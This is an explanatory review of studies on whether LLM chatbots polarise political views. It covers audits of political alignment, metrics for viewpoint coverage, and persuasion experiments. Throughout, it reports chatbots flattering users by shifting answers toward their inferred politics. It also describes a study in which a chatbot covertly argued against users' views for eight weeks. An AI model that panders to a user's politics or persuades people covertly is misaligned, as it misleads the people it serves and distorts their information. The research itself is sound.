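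*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated users revealed their views on a topic in small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, and its average score ranged from 8.40 to 4.82 depending on the user's views. Grok 4.3 took a position only 15% of the time, and those answers averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and 0 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma 4 never took a position. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position for every user.

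Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either. Such an answer may have high viewpoint coverage, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault.

Chatbots can adapt their answers to a user's politics even when the user doesn't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had language models play users who never named their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that political statements saved in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions affected its answers to unrelated questions.

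One-sided retrieval, in which a search returns passages from only one side, can also lead to one-sided answers. The user's question can cause this, because a search for the benefits of a policy mostly finds documents about its benefits.

People could also sort themselves by choosing different models. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

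Some products already differ in this way. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The comparison does not show whether liberals and conservatives choose different encyclopedias.

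### The same view for everyone

Chatbots could also have the opposite effect and draw everyone towards the same narrow set of opinions. In a Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch found that all the widely used chatbots tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, a news site that summarised the analysis, Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left, even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable".

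Those findings can be compatible with the audits by Timoneda and by Bisbee and colleagues, in which chatbots moved towards the user, although the two seem to conflict. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 4.82 for the users it treated as most conservative. That is far below its answers to liberals, but it is still moderate and would pull a strong opponent of abortion towards the centre.

This kind of influence can also occur outside political conversations. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a study in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored them. If millions of people get suggestions with the same slant, their opinions could become more alike. That might reduce polarisation, but it would also narrow the range of views, which is the concern behind knowledge collapse.

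### Which metric detects which problem

Suppose half of a model's users support a car ban and half oppose it. The table compares four ways the model could answer them. Each answer falls into one of three categories: for, against, or both sides.

| The model's behaviour | Entropy of all answers | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' answers | Viewpoint coverage of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
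| Agrees with each user | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Picks a side at random | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the same side for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sets out both sides for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy over all users is highest for the model that agrees with everyone, although each user sees only one side. It is zero for the model that sets out both sides. The two groups are equally large, so the entropies are related as follows:

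entropy of all answers = average entropy within each group + divergence between the groups

An evaluator therefore has to report the two parts separately. The divergence detects agreement with the user, while viewpoint coverage shows whether a single reader gets more than one side. Low entropy with low viewpoint coverage indicates that everyone is getting the same narrow view.

A model's average position can also hide one-sided answers. Timoneda points out that a system can average 5 on abortion either by giving liberals and conservatives opposite answers or by giving everyone a balanced one. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tested ten models on ten political topics, therefore recommends measuring how far a model's stance moves as well as where it starts.

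Leaving the user's politics out of the prompt doesn't solve this. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With the standard audit prompt, the models picked the option associated with Democrats 75% of the time. Part of the left-leaning bias found in such audits may therefore come from models agreeing with a user they assume is left-leaning. Tests of viewpoint coverage should also include prompts that reveal an opinion, since PluralEval found that coverage falls with such prompts.

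An evaluator can detect one-sided retrieval by comparing the viewpoints in the retrieved passages with those in the whole collection, as RADio does for news. Detecting the effect of political camps using different models requires data on who uses which model, because each model may respond to all its users in the same way.

### Conversational search and selective exposure

Selective exposure is the tendency to look for information that supports one's existing views. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether chatbots increase it. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt and write a short essay. One group used a conventional search engine. The other two used a GPT-4 chatbot, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems searched the same balanced set of documents.

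For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that favoured the person's view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. Afterwards, chatbot users also agreed more strongly with an article that supported their view than with one that opposed it. But their own attitudes didn't change significantly, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of the search engine users.

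In a second experiment, 148 more people used a chatbot that favoured or opposed their view. It searched only documents that were neutral or on one side, and the researchers instructed it to favour that side. They compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots.

| Outcome | Chatbot agrees | Neutral | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favouring the user's view minus queries against it | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
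| Essay sentences favouring the user's view minus sentences against it | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Movement towards a stronger version of the user's view, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Attitudes changed 0.39 standard deviations more with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The effect on queries was much clearer. Users of the agreeing chatbot didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so they may not have realised they were seeing only one side.

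Sharma and colleagues changed the documents and the instructions together, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied the information and the tone separately in a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, while flattery had a smaller effect of its own. Removing flattery from a chatbot's answers would therefore leave much of the problem if the facts were still one-sided.

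### Flattering chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, similarly found that short conversations with chatbots that agreed with participants made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged participants had the opposite effect. The three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly by selecting facts that favoured one side, and participants enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them.

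Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeing ones were highly biased. User ratings are therefore a poor check on one-sidedness, and training models to get high ratings could increase it.

Models often agree with users on non-political matters too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The finding concerns personal conduct, so it shows that such agreement is widespread but doesn't show that it polarises anyone.

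### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments pay people to have a political conversation, which they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

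- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the participant's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Open persuasion.** Participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.
- **Control.** Participants used an ordinary chatbot and ended with a conversation about autumn.

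On an index of three questions, covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion moved this share by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points.

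Covert persuasion had little effect partly because participants rarely encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economics story and conversation starters to the service. The mentions were also brief. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

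The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it positively. The effect on attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so some of the effect of a directed conversation can last.

### What this implies for slanted answers

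The results suggest that a slant matters mainly when users ask about politics directly. Its average effect on a population depends on how many people have such conversations:

average shift = share of people who have a persuasive conversation × average shift among those people

If 5% of users had a conversation that moved support by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about 1 point. Eight weeks of covert persuasion produced about the same average shift, but spread over far more people. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 0.51% involved elections and voting and about 5.75% involved politics, public policy or social issues. The share of users who discuss politics at least once must be higher than these shares of conversations. But these users may also have firmer opinions than the experiment's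 participants, which would make them harder to persuade.

The chatbot in the experiment always argued against the participant's view, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from agreement. If the chatbot had worked well, supporters and opponents of basic income would have moved closer together. Users also reacted differently from those in the study by Rathje and colleagues. The covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot secretly argues against its users therefore risks losing them, a deterrent that doesn't apply when the chatbot flatters them.

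### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

A direct answer from an AI system can persuade people more than a skilled human can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

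| Persuader | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

These are points of average agreement, so they aren't comparable with the 21-point change in the share of supporters in the basic-income study.

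The AI systems' advantage came from how much information they could provide. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits the evidence that a one-sided selection of facts changes attitudes more than flattery does. It also means that a long answer whose accurate claims all support one conclusion could be more persuasive than a short opinion, and a fact-checker would still give it a high score.

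### Whether opposing views harden opinions

Adding other views to one-sided answers may not reduce polarisation. Some earlier research suggested that exposure to opposing views could increase it. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats showed no significant change. Paudel and Bernstein (2021) summarise related studies in *Random Walks with Erasure*, a paper on recommending political content. They report that opposing views are most likely to harden the opinions of people who already feel strongly, and that this effect is weaker among moderates and in two-sided debates.

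The chatbot experiments provide strong evidence against a general backfire effect. In the basic-income study, the open conversation moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations and opponents 0.22 standard deviations towards the other side. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Rathje and colleagues also found that disagreeing chatbots made attitudes less extreme.

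Participants in the Twitter experiment saw many messages from recognisable political opponents, whereas most of these chatbots presented arguments without a party label. These differences could explain the Twitter result. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of party labels by having 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue the participant had chosen.

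The main outcome was how much warmer participants felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mostly because participants felt warmer towards opponents. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because participants felt cooler towards their own side. A disagreeing chatbot from the other party reduced it by 3.0 points, but this result disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

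Participants' own positions hardly changed, and nearly all the effects had disappeared after a month. Participants also found conversations that broke expectations less satisfying. The study suggests that who expresses a view can matter as much as whether an answer includes it. An answer that assigns one position to Democrats and the opposite one to Republicans could have high viewpoint coverage and still confirm what readers expect of their opponents.

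### Trials of balanced answers

There is much less evidence about chatbots that set out several viewpoints than about chatbots that argue against the user. The closest test is in the study by Sharma and colleagues, where a neutral chatbot summarised documents from both sides. On average, its users' attitudes didn't change. This was slightly better than the result for the agreeing chatbot, but the balanced answers didn't bring people closer together, and participants still preferred articles that supported their views.

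*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations with language models against deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses policies after reading background material. After talking to a model, people changed their answers on American political issues by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale. Earlier research found that deliberative polls can reduce polarisation, but this average doesn't show whether conversations with a model do the same, because it counts movement in either direction.

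Asking people to make arguments may reduce polarisation more than giving them arguments to read. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued for or against their own position, either with a chatbot or in an essay. In the chatbot conversations, arguing for their own position reduced polarisation more than arguing the other side, when measured immediately afterwards. Whether the chatbot was adversarial or collaborative made little difference for people defending their own view.

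None of these experiments varied viewpoint coverage by itself. A direct test would give people on both sides of an issue answers of equal length and accuracy, some with one viewpoint and others with several, and measure how far apart the two sides are weeks later. Until someone runs such a trial, we won't know whether a higher OvertonScore would reduce polarisation. The case for broader answers currently rests more on informing readers than on reducing polarisation, and developers still have to avoid false balance.

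### Polarisation across whole populations

The closest evidence at a larger scale comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in the site's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The study scored each comment by how closely its wording matched liberal or conservative speeches in Congress. Comments by liberal users became more liberal and those by conservative users more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less toxic and hostile, so affective polarisation fell while ideological polarisation rose.

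The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI assistance. Comments that a model had probably helped to write were more likely to echo the post they replied to. Both findings fit the idea that agreement drives polarisation. But Wang and colleagues had to infer AI use from features such as length and predictable wording. They also measured what people posted, not what they believed, and someone who lets a chatbot write a more partisan comment may not have changed their opinion.

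Nobody has shown that chatbots have made a whole population more or less polarised. The experiments cover single issues and most last only minutes, while the eight-week study tested one topic among paid volunteers. To measure the effect on a country, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and record the political answers chatbots gave them. They would also need a comparison group that used chatbots less for reasons unrelated to politics, since polarisation in the United States was already rising before chatbots existed.
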